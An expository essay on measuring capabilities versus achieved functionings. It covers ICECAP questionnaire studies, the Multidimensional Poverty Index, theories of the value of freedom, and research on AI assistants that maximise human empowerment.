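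The Chinese version gives more guidance. *Capability wellbeing of parents caring for children with rare diseases* reports that the developers added a short introduction explaining that capability has to do with the respondent's health, work, family finances and relationships, which should steer people towards combined capability. They also replaced "love/friendship" with "kindness", which may be easier to answer but has a slightly different meaning.

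People with dementia find the capability questions much harder. Kinchin, Conlon and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reporting quality of life in mild-to-moderate Alzheimer's disease and Lewy body dementia*, asked 23 people living at home in Ireland to think aloud while completing two ICECAP questionnaires and two about health. The error rates were 13.7% and 18.3% on the capability questionnaires, and 5.1% and 8.4% on the health questionnaires. About half of the errors came from misunderstanding the question, often because of abstract ideas such as dignity, and poor memory was rarely the cause. Participants also had trouble separating what they could do from what they did. Kinchin and colleagues suggest tying the questions to concrete experiences. After their own think-aloud interviews, Al-Janabi and colleagues likewise expected people to do better with concrete questions, such as whether they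 could walk to the shops.

### Would they give the same answer again?

If people have a settled view of what they can do, their answers shouldn't change much from one week to the next. In *Test–Retest Reliability of Capability Measurement in the UK General Population*, Al-Janabi, Flynn and colleagues (2014) had 237 people complete ICECAP-A and EQ-5D online twice, two weeks apart. They dropped the 50 who reported a change in their health or well-being, leaving 187.

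Of these, 84% changed at least one of their five ICECAP-A answers, while 38% changed an answer on EQ-5D. Judging from the reported counts, people changed about a third of their ICECAP-A answers. Most of the changes must have been small, because average agreement was 88–90% when Al-Janabi and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses.

Some of this agreement would occur by chance, since many people choose the same popular answers. A statistic called kappa allows for this:

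κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On the stability question, observed agreement was 0.90 and chance would have produced about 0.74, so κ was about 0.61. Across the five ICECAP-A questions, κ ranged from 0.52 to 0.61, compared with 0.60 to 0.79 for EQ-5D. Overall scores on the two occasions had a correlation of 0.72 for ICECAP-A and 0.83 for EQ-5D. Roughly speaking, 72% of the variation in ICECAP-A scores reflected lasting differences between people, and the rest was noise.

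The comparison is a little unfair to ICECAP-A, which offers four answers to each question where this version of EQ-5D offered three. Also, 35% of the sample had perfect health scores both times, which makes it easy for EQ-5D to appear consistent. Noise of this size matters little in a study that averages over hundreds of patients, but it matters a great deal when the aim is to learn what one person is able to do. Consistent answers can also be wrong. A man who always reports how much love he has, instead of how much he could have, would do very well in a retest even though his answers don't describe his capability.

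### Can someone else answer for her?

Some people are too ill to answer. *Construct validity of measures of care home resident quality of life* describes a study in England in which staff completed ICECAP-O for residents, although it has no formal proxy version. Kinghorn and Afentou (2020), in *Proxy responses to ICECAP-A*, examined how much such answers depend on who gives them. At workshops in the English West Midlands, 62 members of the public read short descriptions of imaginary people and filled in ICECAP-A on their behalf. The table gives the results for the four descriptions in the final version.

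| Person described | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 19-year-old with depression | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| 29-year-old with a planned pregnancy | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| 47-year-old with severe visual impairment | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 68-year-old with dementia | 0.43 | 0.16 |

On average, participants ranked the four imaginary people in a plausible order, but they disagreed widely about each one. Their scores for the person with dementia ranged from 0 to 0.93, nearly the whole scale. When the 62 participants filled in the questionnaire about themselves, their scores had a standard deviation of 0.14, roughly the same as the spread in their scores for a single imaginary person.

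Participants' age, sex and own well-being did not explain the differences. The discussions afterwards suggested that some had judged from the facts while others had tried to answer as the person would. The depressed 19-year-old lived with his or her family and had friends. Some participants concluded from this that love and support were available, while others concluded that someone so depressed could not feel them. For the person with dementia, answering from the person's point of view could instead give a higher rating than judging from the facts, since one participant thought that people with dementia mostly believe they are independent when they aren't.

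These disagreements are about what "being able" means, and they resemble Dagsvik's distinction between options that are objectively available and those a person can make full use of. A relative or nurse would know far more about the person than a short description conveys, and might guess less. But she would still have to decide whether to report what is available to a depressed man or what he can make use of. Kinghorn and Afentou recommend having the same proxy answer each time, so that a change in the score at least reflects a change that one person has noticed.

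### Do the answers differ from functioning?

If people understand the questions, some of them should report being able to do more than they do. Al-Janabi tested this directly by printing two rows of answers under each ICECAP-A heading, one for what respondents were able to do and one for what they actually did. The questionnaire went by post to people who had already taken part in a study of families affected by meningitis, and 943 of them completed at least part of both versions. They gave 4,637 pairs of answers:

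| | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Capability above functioning | 572 | 12% |
| Capability equal to functioning | 3,977 | 86% |
| Capability below functioning | 88 | 2% |

Of the 895 people who answered every question, 34% reported being able to do more than they did in at least one area of life. Nearly all these gaps were a single level, such as being able to achieve in "all" aspects of life but doing so in "many". Gaps were most common for achievement (17%) and least common for attachment (8%). The next table shows how often people in different groups reported gaps.

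| | Degree | No degree | Impaired health | Full health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 13.0% | 7.7% | 14.7% | 5.4% |
| Achievement | 20.6% | 13.8% | 20.9% | 12.2% |
| Stability | 16.6% | 7.9% | 14.5% | 8.3% |
| Attachment | 10.9% | 6.0% | 11.4% | 3.5% |
| Enjoyment | Not significant | Not significant | 18.6% | 7.8% |

Perhaps capability and functioning really are the same for most people in these areas. Nearly everyone wants love, security and enjoyment, so those who can have them usually do. The four levels are also broad enough to hide small differences. If this is right, researchers lose little by measuring functionings, at least for things as general as these.

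Alternatively, many respondents may have treated the two rows as one question and given the same answer twice. The think-aloud interviews make this quite plausible. The survey can't tell us how often it happened, because the share of answers with a gap is the product of two unknowns:

share with a gap = share where the respondent separates the two questions × share of those where the two differ

A result of 12% could mean that everyone separated the questions and the true answers differed 12% of the time. It could also mean that people separated the questions in a quarter of cases and the true answers differed in about half of those. This is the same difficulty as with q = r × p, but it applies to people's answers instead of their behaviour.

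The gaps were concentrated in a minority of people. If everyone had the same independent 12% chance of a gap in each of the five areas, about 47% would report at least one and between 1% and 2% would report three or more. The actual figures were 34% and 8%. We would see this pattern if only some people distinguished between the questions, or if some people had many unused options and others had few.

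The effect of education is just as ambiguous. Graduates reported about the same functionings as other people but higher capabilities. They may have more freedom to turn down things they could have, or they may be better at distinguishing questions about capability from questions about functioning. Al-Janabi notes that a government that wanted to raise capability might spend more on education and less on health care, since capability varied more with education and functioning more with health. But if graduates are only better at distinguishing the questions, their higher capability scores don't support spending more on education.

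The result for health raises a further problem, because it suggests that not all gaps come from choice. Someone with chronic pain may report that she is able to enjoy life a great deal but currently doesn't. She may be thinking of what she could do before she fell ill, or hopes to do when she recovers. In Sen's terms, if the pain now prevents her from enjoying life, that enjoyment isn't in her capability set, and her two answers should be the same. The survey didn't ask people why they had a gap, so the 12% combines things they had turned down with things they couldn't have.

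Putting the two rows side by side may also have prompted people to look for a difference that they wouldn't otherwise have reported. Some of the gaps must be mistakes. In 2% of pairs, people reported doing more than they were able to do, which is impossible. If mistakes are equally likely in both directions, they also account for 2 percentage points of the 12%. Al-Janabi used a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to reach instead of people drawn at random from the population. Three quarters were women and 45% had degrees. Since graduates reported more gaps, a sample with fewer of them would probably have produced a lower figure.

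Most validation studies can't show whether these questionnaires measure capabilities or achieved functionings, because they only check whether capability scores are related to other measures in the expected way. Mitchell and colleagues found that people with more severe depression had lower ICECAP-A scores, as they had predicted. More recently, *Capability versus health* reported a correlation of 0.66 between ICECAP-O and EQ-5D scores among older Chinese patients with Kashin-Beck disease, which damages bones and joints. *Psychometric properties of the ICECAP-SCM capability-wellbeing measure in specialist palliative care units* carried out similar checks in Austrian hospitals. These results show that the questionnaires measure something about well-being that overlaps with health but isn't identical to it. But a questionnaire about how much love, security and independence people actually have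 could pass the same tests.

### Do people know what they are capable of?

Gasper used the example of the science teacher described earlier to question whether people know their own capabilities. People asked whether they can "achieve and progress in all aspects of life" must make a judgement at least as difficult as the teacher's.

People seem willing and able to complete these questionnaires, but that doesn't show that they know the answers. In Al-Janabi's survey, more than 90% of respondents completed each capability question, almost as many as completed the questions about functioning. During the think-aloud interviews, however, some participants seemed to work out their view of their capabilities as they went along, using the questionnaire as a guide. This would help explain why people changed a third of their answers within two weeks, since an opinion that someone has just formed is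 likely to depend on what happens to be on her mind.

A better reply is to ask about small, everyday options, for which the doubt is much weaker. For example, Amina knows whether she has to ask her husband before she goes to the market. But it takes many such questions to cover a life. The researchers who designed ICECAP-A chose five broad questions because they wanted something short enough for a clinical trial. Anand and colleagues chose a longer list of more specific questions, and in 2008 a project published by the Glasgow Centre for Public Health (GCPH) used five focus groups to find out how members of the public understood them.

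### One answer at a time

Karimi and colleagues raise an objection that would apply even if everyone understood the questions and knew the answers. Taken literally, "are you able to" asks for the most a person could achieve in one area of life, regardless of the others. Suppose the single parent described earlier could have level 4 for achievement and level 2 for time with the children by taking a job, or could have level 2 for achievement and level 4 for time. The questionnaire would record (4, 4), a combination that isn't in the parent's capability set.

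Where there is no such conflict, the recorded combination is at least possible, but it leaves out the rest of the set. Karimi and colleagues compare two people whose sets are

{(1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 4), (4, 4)} and {(1, 1), (4, 4)}

Both would answer 4 and 4, although one has twice as many options as the other. This can happen in practice because being able to do a lot of something doesn't always mean being able to do less of it. Someone may be able to choose between a 40-hour job and no job, but have no part-time option. The ICECAP score has the same limitation, since it reflects only the value of the one recorded combination, an approach economists call elementary evaluation. This ignores the value of having a choice, which was Sen's main reason for looking at capability sets.

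Some respondents don't take the questions literally, which partly answers the objection. In the think-aloud interviews, one participant pointed out that a married person is never completely independent financially, and others mentioned their families as constraints. These people were reporting what they could have alongside their other commitments, so their answers may well describe a combination open to them. But others ignored such commitments, and a researcher can't tell from the completed forms alone which kind of answer each person gave.

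Karimi and colleagues suggest asking people for the most they could achieve given their previous answers. The parent would then answer 4 for achievement and 2 for time with the children, a combination the parent could really have. If the questions came in the opposite order, the answers would be 4 for time with the children and 2 for achievement. Asking in both orders would reveal the conflict, but five areas of life can be put in 120 orders. Karimi and colleagues accept that their proposal may not be practical. It would also record only one of the available combinations, so they recommend adding a separate measure of how much choice a person has, which researchers still have to develop.

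## Why official measures still count outcomes

Official statistics rarely include questions about what people are able to do. Even the Human Development Index, the best-known index inspired by the capability approach, combines two achievements with a resource. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) scores each country from 0 to 1 on health, education and income, and takes the geometric mean:

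HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

The Human Development Index measures health by life expectancy, with 20 years scoring 0 and 85 years scoring 1, so a life expectancy of 72 scores 0.8. It measures education by combining the schooling adults have had with the schooling children can expect, and income by the logarithm of national income per person. Because these are all national averages, the index can't show whether the people who die young are the same people who never went to school.

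The global Multidimensional Poverty Index can show this kind of overlap because it uses data on individual households. UNDP and the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative have published it since 2010.

### What the poverty index records

The index has ten indicators. The table follows the definitions in UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) and sorts the indicators into functionings and resources.

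| Indicator | A household is deprived if | Weight | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | A child, or an adult under 70, is undernourished | 1/6 | Functioning |
| Child mortality | A child under 18 has died in the past five years | 1/6 | Functioning |
| Years of schooling | Nobody old enough has completed six years of school | 1/6 | Functioning |
| School attendance | A child young enough for class eight or below is not at school | 1/6 | Functioning |
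| Cooking fuel | It cooks with dung, wood, charcoal or coal | 1/18 | Resource |
| Sanitation | Its toilet is below standard or shared with other households | 1/18 | Resource |
| Drinking water | It has no safe source, or the round trip takes at least 30 minutes | 1/18 | Resource |
| Electricity | It has none | 1/18 | Resource |
| Housing | The floor, roof or walls are made of inadequate materials | 1/18 | Resource |
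| Assets | It has no car or truck, and at most one smaller item such as a radio or bicycle | 1/18 | Resource |

Functionings therefore have two thirds of the weight and resources one third. The resources partly stand in for functionings that are harder to measure. Clean cooking fuel, for example, makes it easier to breathe clean air at home. Resources also give a little evidence of unused options, since a family with electricity could read after dark even if nobody does. But counting resources leaves out conversion factors, so a toilet at the bottom of a steep flight of steps counts in full for a resident who can't walk.

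In the index, a household's score is the sum of the weights of its deprivations. If the score is at least one third, everyone in the household counts as poor. Suppose Grace's household has an undernourished child, cooks with wood, has no electricity and shares a toilet with neighbours. Its score is 1/6 + 3/18 = 1/3, so Grace counts as poor. If the child were well nourished, the score would be 1/6 and Grace would not count as poor, even though nothing about her own life had changed.

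The value of the index for a country is

MPI = H × A

where H is the share of people who are poor and A is the average score among them. UNDP's *Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2025) gives the figures for Vanuatu in 2023. There, 27.8% of people were poor and their average score was 42.1%, so the index was 0.278 × 0.421 = 0.117. If a poor household lost its electricity, H would stay the same but A would rise, so governments get credit for helping the poorest people even if those people remain poor.

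Poverty was far more widespread in Afghanistan, where 64.9% of people were poor, with an average score of 55.5%, giving an index of 0.36, according to UNDP estimates reported in Khaama Press' *UN Report Finds 1.2 Billion People in Poverty*. Living standards, which cover the six resources, accounted for 56.2% of the index in Vanuatu but only 33.4% in Afghanistan, where education accounted for 42.5%. The Taliban have barred Afghan girls from school after the sixth year, but a girl kept at home by the ban counts the same in the index as a girl who has left school for some other reason.

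In the 2026 update, 1.2 billion (18.9%) of the 6.3 billion people in 108 countries were poor. Just over half of them, 616 million, lived in Sub-Saharan Africa. The total was 51.5 million higher than in the previous update, the first rise since the index began. WAM's *Rise in poverty is ‘a wake-up call for the world’* (2026) explains that nearly 16 million of the increase came from new population estimates for 95 countries that had no new survey. The rest came from 13 countries with new surveys and reflects changes in poverty, population and which indicators the surveys covered, so we can't treat the whole increase as a sign that people's lives got worse.

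### The practical case for outcomes

Dehingia, a statistician at UNDP, explains that UNDP and its Oxford partners use existing national surveys for the index, such as the Demographic and Health Surveys, rather than running their own. Interviewers for these surveys have been weighing children and asking about schooling for decades. To measure what people could do, UNDP would have to persuade dozens of governments to add questions, and it would have no earlier answers to compare with the new ones. At present it can follow trends in 89 countries.

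A separate survey of capabilities would not solve the problem. The index depends on knowing which deprivations occur in the same household, so all the answers have to come from the same people.

Outcomes are also easier to compare across countries. A child's weight means much the same in Nepal as in Angola, but a question about ability may change meaning in translation, as one did in the Chinese version of ICECAP-A. People's expectations differ between countries too, so those with the fewest options might not report the most obstacles.

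Governments also need a measure they can use. Alkire (2015) argues in *The Capability Approach and Well-Being Measurement for Public Policy* that a good measure should be easy to explain and replicate, and should help officials find the people who are worst off. Alkire and the economist James Foster designed the method behind the poverty index. With it, an education ministry can see how much of a region's poverty comes from missed schooling. Mexico, Chile, Colombia and Bhutan have adopted official indices of this type. The World Bank's alternative relies even more on resources. Lara Ibarra, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *April 2026 Update to the Multidimensional Poverty Measure* as combining education and basic services with whether people live on less than $3 a day.

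In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), Sen accepted that practical limits on data may often confine an analysis to the combination of functionings people achieved, though ideally it should consider their full freedom to choose between combinations. He did not give up this principle, and Alkire notes that in 2009 he was still rejecting measures based only on functionings.

### When the chosen life is enough

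Some economists argue that outcomes would be sufficient even with perfect data. Under elementary evaluation, a capability set is worth as much as one of its members, usually the best. If v(b) is the value of a combination of functionings b, the value of the set Q is

V(Q) = max v(b), for b in Q

Suppose a woman can choose between lives worth 3, 5 and 8. Under elementary evaluation, her set is worth 8, the value of the best life in it. If she always picks the best life open to her, a researcher can value the set by observing the life she leads, without knowing her other options.

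As Sen pointed out, however, people don't always choose what is best for themselves. If Miriam could take a job abroad and have a life worth 8 to her, but stays to nurse her father and has one worth 5, a survey would record 5 even though her capability set is worth 8. The value of the life she chose is only a lower bound on the value of her set.

There may also be no single best life. Saith (2001), in *Capabilities*, gives the example of choosing between being well nourished but unable to travel and being moderately nourished but able to travel. If we can't say which is better, we can't say which one determines the set's value. It is also unclear whose judgement should decide. The poverty index applies the same weights to everyone, so observing people's choices is enough only if their priorities broadly match those weights.

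Inferring what people could achieve from what they did achieve is most plausible for things that nearly everyone wants. Hardly anyone wants to be malnourished or to lose a child, so when these things happen we can usually conclude that people could not prevent them. Saith observes that basic functionings like these vary a good deal between people in poor countries but much less in rich ones. Studies of poverty in rich countries therefore look at activities such as travelling and entertaining friends, which depend more on taste. This helps explain why the EU survey asks whether people can't afford a drink with friends, while the global index can use undernourishment without information about its cause.

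Alkire argues that the poverty index could measure a lack of capability under two conditions. Most people would have to want each item on the list, and the cutoff would have to allow for those who choose to go without one or two. Suppose that in a town where nobody lacks opportunities, 2% of households choose to go without each of the four functionings, and that these choices are independent. If one deprivation were enough to make a household poor, 7.8% of households would wrongly count as poor. With the one-third cutoff, a household must lack at least two of the four, so only about 0.2% would wrongly count as poor.

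The choices may not be independent. People who reject modern life for religious or political reasons may give up several items together, so the cutoff protects them less. Alkire acknowledges that the method allows everyone the same amount of voluntary abstention, although the true amount may vary, and that it can only be roughly accurate.

Bhutan's Gross National Happiness Index extends the method well beyond basic needs. It covers nine areas of life and measures whether people have enough in each, rather than whether they are deprived. Because these standards are higher, more people may fall short by choice, which makes it harder to infer a lack of opportunity from a shortfall.

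### Children and others who can't choose

The case for outcomes is even stronger for young children. If a five-year-old refuses to eat or go to school, few people would say her freedom justifies letting her go hungry or stay illiterate. What she can do as an adult will depend largely on whether she was fed and taught. This matters for the poverty index because 617 million of the people it counts as poor, or 51.5%, are under 18.

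Each child gets the score of her household, so the 617 million may include children who are not themselves deprived of food or schooling. Outcomes also don't show whether a child is out of school because her parents were unable to send her or because they were unwilling to. A grant for school fees would help only in the first case.

Alkire reports a similar argument about severely disabled people and patients in intensive care, for whom functionings may be the best indicators available. This is convincing for someone who is unconscious, but less so for disabled people in general, many of whom can explain what they would like to do and what stops them. Even the people with dementia whom Kinchin and colleagues interviewed managed to answer most of the capability questions.

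### Fleurbaey's case for achievements

The economist Marc Fleurbaey has argued that achievements matter in themselves, so a measure of well-being should not be based on opportunities alone. Suppose two men have the same wages and the same shops nearby. One buys food, while the other gambles his money away and goes hungry. If we judge them only by their options on payday, they are equally well off. We can hold the gambler responsible for his hunger and still think he is worse off.

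To take account of freedom as well, Fleurbaey turns to refined functionings, which describe what a person does together with what she could have done instead. In the case of nourishment, there are four:

| | Had an alternative | Had no alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Nourished | A free person who eats | A prisoner whom the guards force to eat |
| Undernourished | A person who is fasting | A person who is starving |

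A measure based only on achievements distinguishes people who eat from people who don't. A measure based only on the capability set distinguishes people with different options, but it treats the free person who eats and the person who is fasting as equals, because both could do either. With refined functionings, we can distinguish all four combinations of eating or not eating, with or without a choice, and decide how much weight to give each difference.

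Saith describes a Belgian study in which Erik Schokkaert and Luc Van Ootegem put the idea into practice by using a questionnaire to collect information on 46 refined functionings. Saith also mentions Sen's simpler suggestion of treating choosing as one more functioning and recording only whether a person had substantial alternatives.

Fleurbaey's argument gives official statisticians a good reason to keep measuring outcomes, but it doesn't justify measuring only outcomes. The poverty index records people's outcomes but not what alternatives they had. To use refined functionings, UNDP would need to ask people about those alternatives.

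### Does freedom have a value of its own?

Suppose a government closes every newspaper except the one Tomas reads. Under elementary evaluation he has lost nothing, because his favourite is still available. Many people would disagree. Tomas might want a different newspaper next year, a concern the economist David Kreps modelled in his 1979 theory of preference for flexibility. But even if his tastes never change, reading a newspaper because he prefers it seems different from reading the only one the government allows.

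At the other extreme, Pattanaik and Xu's 1990 rule ranks sets by the number of options they contain. Losing any newspaper therefore lowers a set's rank but, as Sen objected, the rule ignores how good each one is. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, add that it can't distinguish between two infinite sets and that it ignores variety. For example, it ranks ten walking routes to work above one walking route and one cycling route, although the second set arguably offers more freedom.

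The poverty index also relies on counting, and Alkire connects it to Pattanaik and Xu's work. But it counts the things people lack from a short list of things nearly everyone values. Sen's objection has much less force here because the list would exclude trivial options such as a tenth brand of washing powder.

Fayard and colleagues propose a compromise between valuing only the best option and valuing variety for its own sake. They score each functioning so that more is always better. Their measure of a set A is

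Φ(A) = ∫ φ(v(a)) da

The integral covers every combination that is no better in any respect than some combination in the person's set. The function v gives the value of each combination, and φ controls how much the better combinations count compared with the others.

Two of the example sets from Fayard and colleagues show the effect of φ. In this illustration, the two functionings are work and social life, each scored from 0 to 10, and v is the sum of the scores. Jonas has only one option, (10, 3), while Elif can choose between (2, 10) and (5, 5). The first two rows of the table give the extremes that Fayard and colleagues describe, and the other three apply their formula with different versions of φ.

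| Rule | Jonas | Elif |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the best option | 13 | 12 |
| Highest value reachable through every mix of work and social life | 3 | 5 |
| Compromise, φ = 1 | 30 | 35 |
| Compromise, φ = v | 195 | 210 |
| Compromise, φ = v² | 1,540 | 1,476 |

Jonas does better if only the best option matters. He scores 3 on the second rule because his social life can't go above 3, however much work he gives up. With φ = 1, the compromise measures the area covered by each person's options, and Elif scores higher. Squaring v gives more weight to the best combinations, so Jonas scores higher again. The ranking therefore depends on φ, which someone has to choose, and reasonable people could disagree about whether Jonas or Elif is better off.

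The measure also assigns no value to an option that is worse in every respect than another in the set. If nourishment is the only functioning on the list, being able to fast adds nothing, so a person who is free to fast and an equally well-nourished prisoner whom guards force to eat have sets of equal value. If the list also includes religious observance, fasting is worse for nourishment but better for observance, so being able to fast can raise the value of the free person's set. The amount of freedom measured therefore depends on how detailed the researcher's list of functionings is.

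These theories make a good case that the best option isn't all that matters, and the difficulty of valuing freedom doesn't show that freedom has no value. But every rule in the table except the first requires knowledge of more than the best option, and a statistical office would also have to defend its choice of φ in public. Understandably, no office has adopted such a measure.

### Two ways to be wrong

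Outcomes are a good substitute for capability when nearly everyone who can achieve something does so, and when we don't mind how they achieved it. If the first condition fails, outcomes can understate capability, and if the second fails, they can overstate it. Alkire cites an example of each from the commission on economic measurement led by Joseph Stiglitz, Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi. A person who is fasting has a poor outcome by choice, while the subjects of a benevolent dictator may have good outcomes that somebody else chose for them.

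The poverty index can make both mistakes. Imagine a couple who give up well-paid city jobs to live in a mountain cabin. They cook with wood, have no electricity, drink from a stream and teach their daughter at home. Their score is 3/18 + 1/6 = 1/3, so the index counts all three as poor, although they could move back next month.

Salma, a hypothetical woman, finished school, eats well and lives in a comfortable house with a car outside, but her husband doesn't let her leave the house without him. They both score 0 on the index. Their scores would match even if the index had an indicator for freedom of movement, because it gives everyone in a household the same score.

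In the countries the index covers, there are probably far more women in Salma's position than families who have chosen to live without electricity. Many of the women surveyed in Malawi had been prevented from going even to their own fields. Interviewers for the Demographic and Health Surveys already collect some of the missing information by asking many married women who decides whether they visit their relatives. But UNDP would have to score people individually to use the answers.

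## AI assistants that try to enlarge human options

An AI assistant meant to give someone more options needs an estimate of what that person is able to do, or it can't tell whether its actions are enlarging those options. A statistical office, by contrast, can publish a poverty index without knowing this about any one person.

In most research on AI assistants, the assistant infers what a person wants from what she does and then helps her get it, but it may infer the wrong goal. *AvE* (short for "Assistance via Empowerment"; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that operates four doors and wrongly concludes that a person wants to go through door B when she wants door C. The paper proposes that the robot instead open whichever doors give her more control over where she ends up, without guessing where she wants to go.

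### Empowerment in bits

AI researchers call this kind of control empowerment. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv gave the term its technical meaning in 2005:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

- A is the person's action, or a series of actions.
- S is the state of the world some time later, such as whether she is at home or out.
- p(a) is the probability that she takes each action.
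- H(S) is our uncertainty about S, in bits, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know her action.

I(A; S) is the mutual information between her actions and later states. It measures how much better we could predict those states if we knew her actions, so it is zero if her actions make no difference. Because it also depends on how often she takes each action, empowerment is defined as the highest value of I(A; S) under any pattern of choices, whether or not she ever behaves that way.

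Suppose a woman can stay in or go out, and always ends up where she chooses to be. The mutual information is highest when she does each half the time, which gives 1 bit. If she stays in 90% of the time, the information in her actual behaviour is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

If she always stays in, it is zero. The table compares four women, including Clare, who likes staying in, and Nadia, whose husband won't let her go out alone.

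| | Able to go out | Evenings at home | Empowerment | Information in her behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | Yes | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Hanna | Yes | 90% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Clare | Yes | 100% | 1 bit | 0 |
| Nadia | No | 100% | 0 | 0 |

An assistant could correct its estimate for Hanna. She sometimes goes out, so the assistant has data on what happens when she does and can calculate what the information would be if she went out half the time. It can't do this for Clare, because the data contain no evenings out, and nothing in her behaviour distinguishes her from Nadia.

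A model that starts from a list of possible actions can make the opposite mistake. If the list includes going out, the model will give Nadia 1 bit as well.

Empowerment accounts for unreliable opportunities, which the notation for capability sets leaves out. If a woman can go out only by bus, and the bus comes half the time, her empowerment is 0.32 bits, the value we get if she tries to go out on 40% of evenings.

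When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes a person can bring about. In the example with the doors, opening door A adds nothing because it is too small for the person to get through, and opening D as well as C adds nothing because both lead to the same place. Apart from leaving out duplicates like these, the measure ranks sets of options as Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule does, so Sen's objection to that rule applies here too.

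### Assuming what people can do

To calculate the maximum, the assistant needs information about which actions a person could take. Du and colleagues supplied this information themselves. In their first experiment, a simulated person tried to reach a goal on a grid, but the way was blocked by heavy blocks that only a robot could move. The robot's program treated any free neighbouring square as one the person could move into. It simulated 1,000 possible sequences of moves and counted the different positions in which the person and the blocks could end up.

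The table shows the results of 100 trials in which four blocks surrounded the person in the middle of the grid. The average number of steps covers successful trials only.

| How the robot chose its actions | Person reached the goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.6 |
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, neither correct | 55% | 3.3 |
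| Inferred the goal from all the squares | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increased empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

When goal inference failed, the robot had usually put a block on top of the real goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the robot no further clues. Increasing the person's empowerment avoided this but took longer, so inferring the goal was better when the robot had a short and correct list of possible goals.

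The 100% success rate depends on the assumption about movement being true. Suppose a wheelchair user has two blocked exits, one with a ramp and one with a step. If the robot is programmed as if she can use any free square, clearing either exit appears equally helpful, and the robot may clear the one with the step.

Du and colleagues also tested the idea on 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could override the player's controls but couldn't see the landing site. Calculating empowerment took too long for a live game, so the program simulated ten random sequences of controls and measured how much the lander's final position varied. Rewarding the copilot for this variation raised the share of successful landings from 17% to 33%. Players also said the copilot made parts of the game easier. They reported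 having more control, but that difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions.

This is good evidence that the copilot helped real people. But the measure describes what the spacecraft can do under random controls, so it would give the same value for a novice and an expert in the same position.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, try to take account of what the person can manage. For each goal g that someone might have, their assistant calculates C(g), the probability that she would reach it if she wanted to. Her power is then

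W = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more. They suggest a value of 2. If a woman could certainly reach either of two places, W is 1 bit. If she sometimes took the wrong bus, and so reached the place she wanted only 90% of the time, W would be log₂(2 × 0.9²), or 0.70 bits. At 75% it would be 0.17. Ordinary empowerment would be 1 bit in all three cases, because it ignores this kind of mistake.

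C(g) is close to what a capability researcher wants to know because it covers goals the person has never pursued, but this also means we can't observe most of its values. Heitzig and Potham assume these values by modeling how rationally people act and what they expect of others, although they mention that researchers might estimate one measure of rationality from observations.

The experiment used a small grid in which a locked door separated a simulated person from her goal. The robot's program treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour when the program contains an accurate account of what the person can do. The experiment didn't test what happens when that account is wrong.

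Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, develop the theory without new experiments. One of their results shows how much can depend on the assumed level of rationality. If the assistant chooses how many options to offer, and each leads to a different outcome, the number that maximises her power is about

k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

where β measures how reliably the person picks what she wants. With ζ = 2, the assistant would offer about six options to someone with a β of 2 and 19 to someone with a β of 3. If it mistook the first person for the second, she would face 19 options and pick the one she wanted only 29% of the time, instead of 60% with six.

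### Estimating ability from behaviour

The alternative is to learn from what people do. Myers, Ellis and colleagues took this approach in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024). They drop the maximum from the definition and use the mutual information in a person's actual behaviour, which they call effective empowerment. The assistant tries to maximise

E = expected value of Σ γᵗ I(Aₜ; S⁺)

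Here Aₜ is the person's action at time t, S⁺ is the state at a randomly chosen later time, and γ is a number below 1 that gives less weight to the distant future. To estimate the mutual information, they train one model to predict later states from her current action and another to predict them without it. The difference between the two predictions shows how much her action mattered to the later state.

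Myers and colleagues say they made this choice partly because they have data only on how people currently behave. They also argue that an assistant should help people reach the states they want, not every possible state. That is reasonable for an assistant that passes a cook the ingredients she uses, but it gives no value to unused options. If the assistant left a heavy box in front of Clare's door, her effective empowerment would still be zero, even though she could no longer go out.

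In tests on grids with up to ten obstacles, the new method did much better than the one from 2020 on all but the easiest version. It also did better in Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare meals together. In the most cramped kitchen, the team scored 91 with the new assistant, 69 with an assistant that acted at random, and 5 with the older method. All the human players were simulated, and Myers and colleagues acknowledge that real people may behave differently.

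They also prove that, over a long enough horizon, high effective empowerment guarantees a minimum average level of success at whatever people are trying to do. The proof assumes that people's possible goals are spread evenly over all states, and that the person and the assistant can reach every state if they act in the right way. The second assumption excludes goals that a person could not reach whatever anyone did.

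*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to assistants that suggest code. Such assistants often write a long passage that begins well and then goes wrong, so the programmer has to repair it. Ellis and colleagues wanted the assistant to write the routine parts and stop when the programmer had a real decision to make.

They trained it on programs that people had already written. Starting at a random point in each program, a language model calculated the probability of each piece of text given the text before it. The assistant then learned to produce the longest continuation whose combined probability stayed above a threshold. For example, suppose the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The combined probability is 0.77 after three pieces and 0.23 after four, so with a threshold of 0.5 the assistant would learn to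 stop after the third.

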